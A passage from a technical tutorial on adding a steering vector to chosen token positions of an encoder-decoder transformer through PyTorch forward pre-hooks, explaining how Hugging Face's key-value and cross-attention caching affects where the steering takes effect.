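        x = args[0].clone()
        pos = torch.arange(seen, seen + x.shape[1])
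        x[:, (pos >= first) & (pos <= last)] += v
        seen += x.shape[1]               # remove this line without a cache
        return (x,) + args[1:]
    return hook

block = hf.decoder.block[3]              # or hf.encoder.block[3]
handle = block.register_forward_pre_hook(steer_target(v, 1, 2))
out = hf.generate(src, attention_mask=mask, do_sample=False,
                  num_beams=1, max_new_tokens=40)
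handle.remove()
```

Removing the encoder hook partway through Hugging Face's `generate` has no effect, because the decoder keeps using the cross-attention keys and values it stored from the steered encoder output.

The decoder hook has to count the tokens it has processed, because with caching it receives only the newest position at each step. Each call to `generate` needs a new hook to reset the count. In the example, the vector directly affects the predictions of the second and third tokens, made at positions 1 and 2. It can also affect later tokens, because layers from the steered block onwards store changed keys and values for those positions, and any changed token stays in the prefix.

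The bridge's `generate` has no cache like Hugging Face's, so it recomputes the earlier positions at each step. A hook that changes only `[:, -1]` would steer the newest position, but the earlier ones would be recomputed without the vector. With Hugging Face's cache, the earlier positions stay steered. Adding the vector to every position the hook receives gives the same intervention in both cases.
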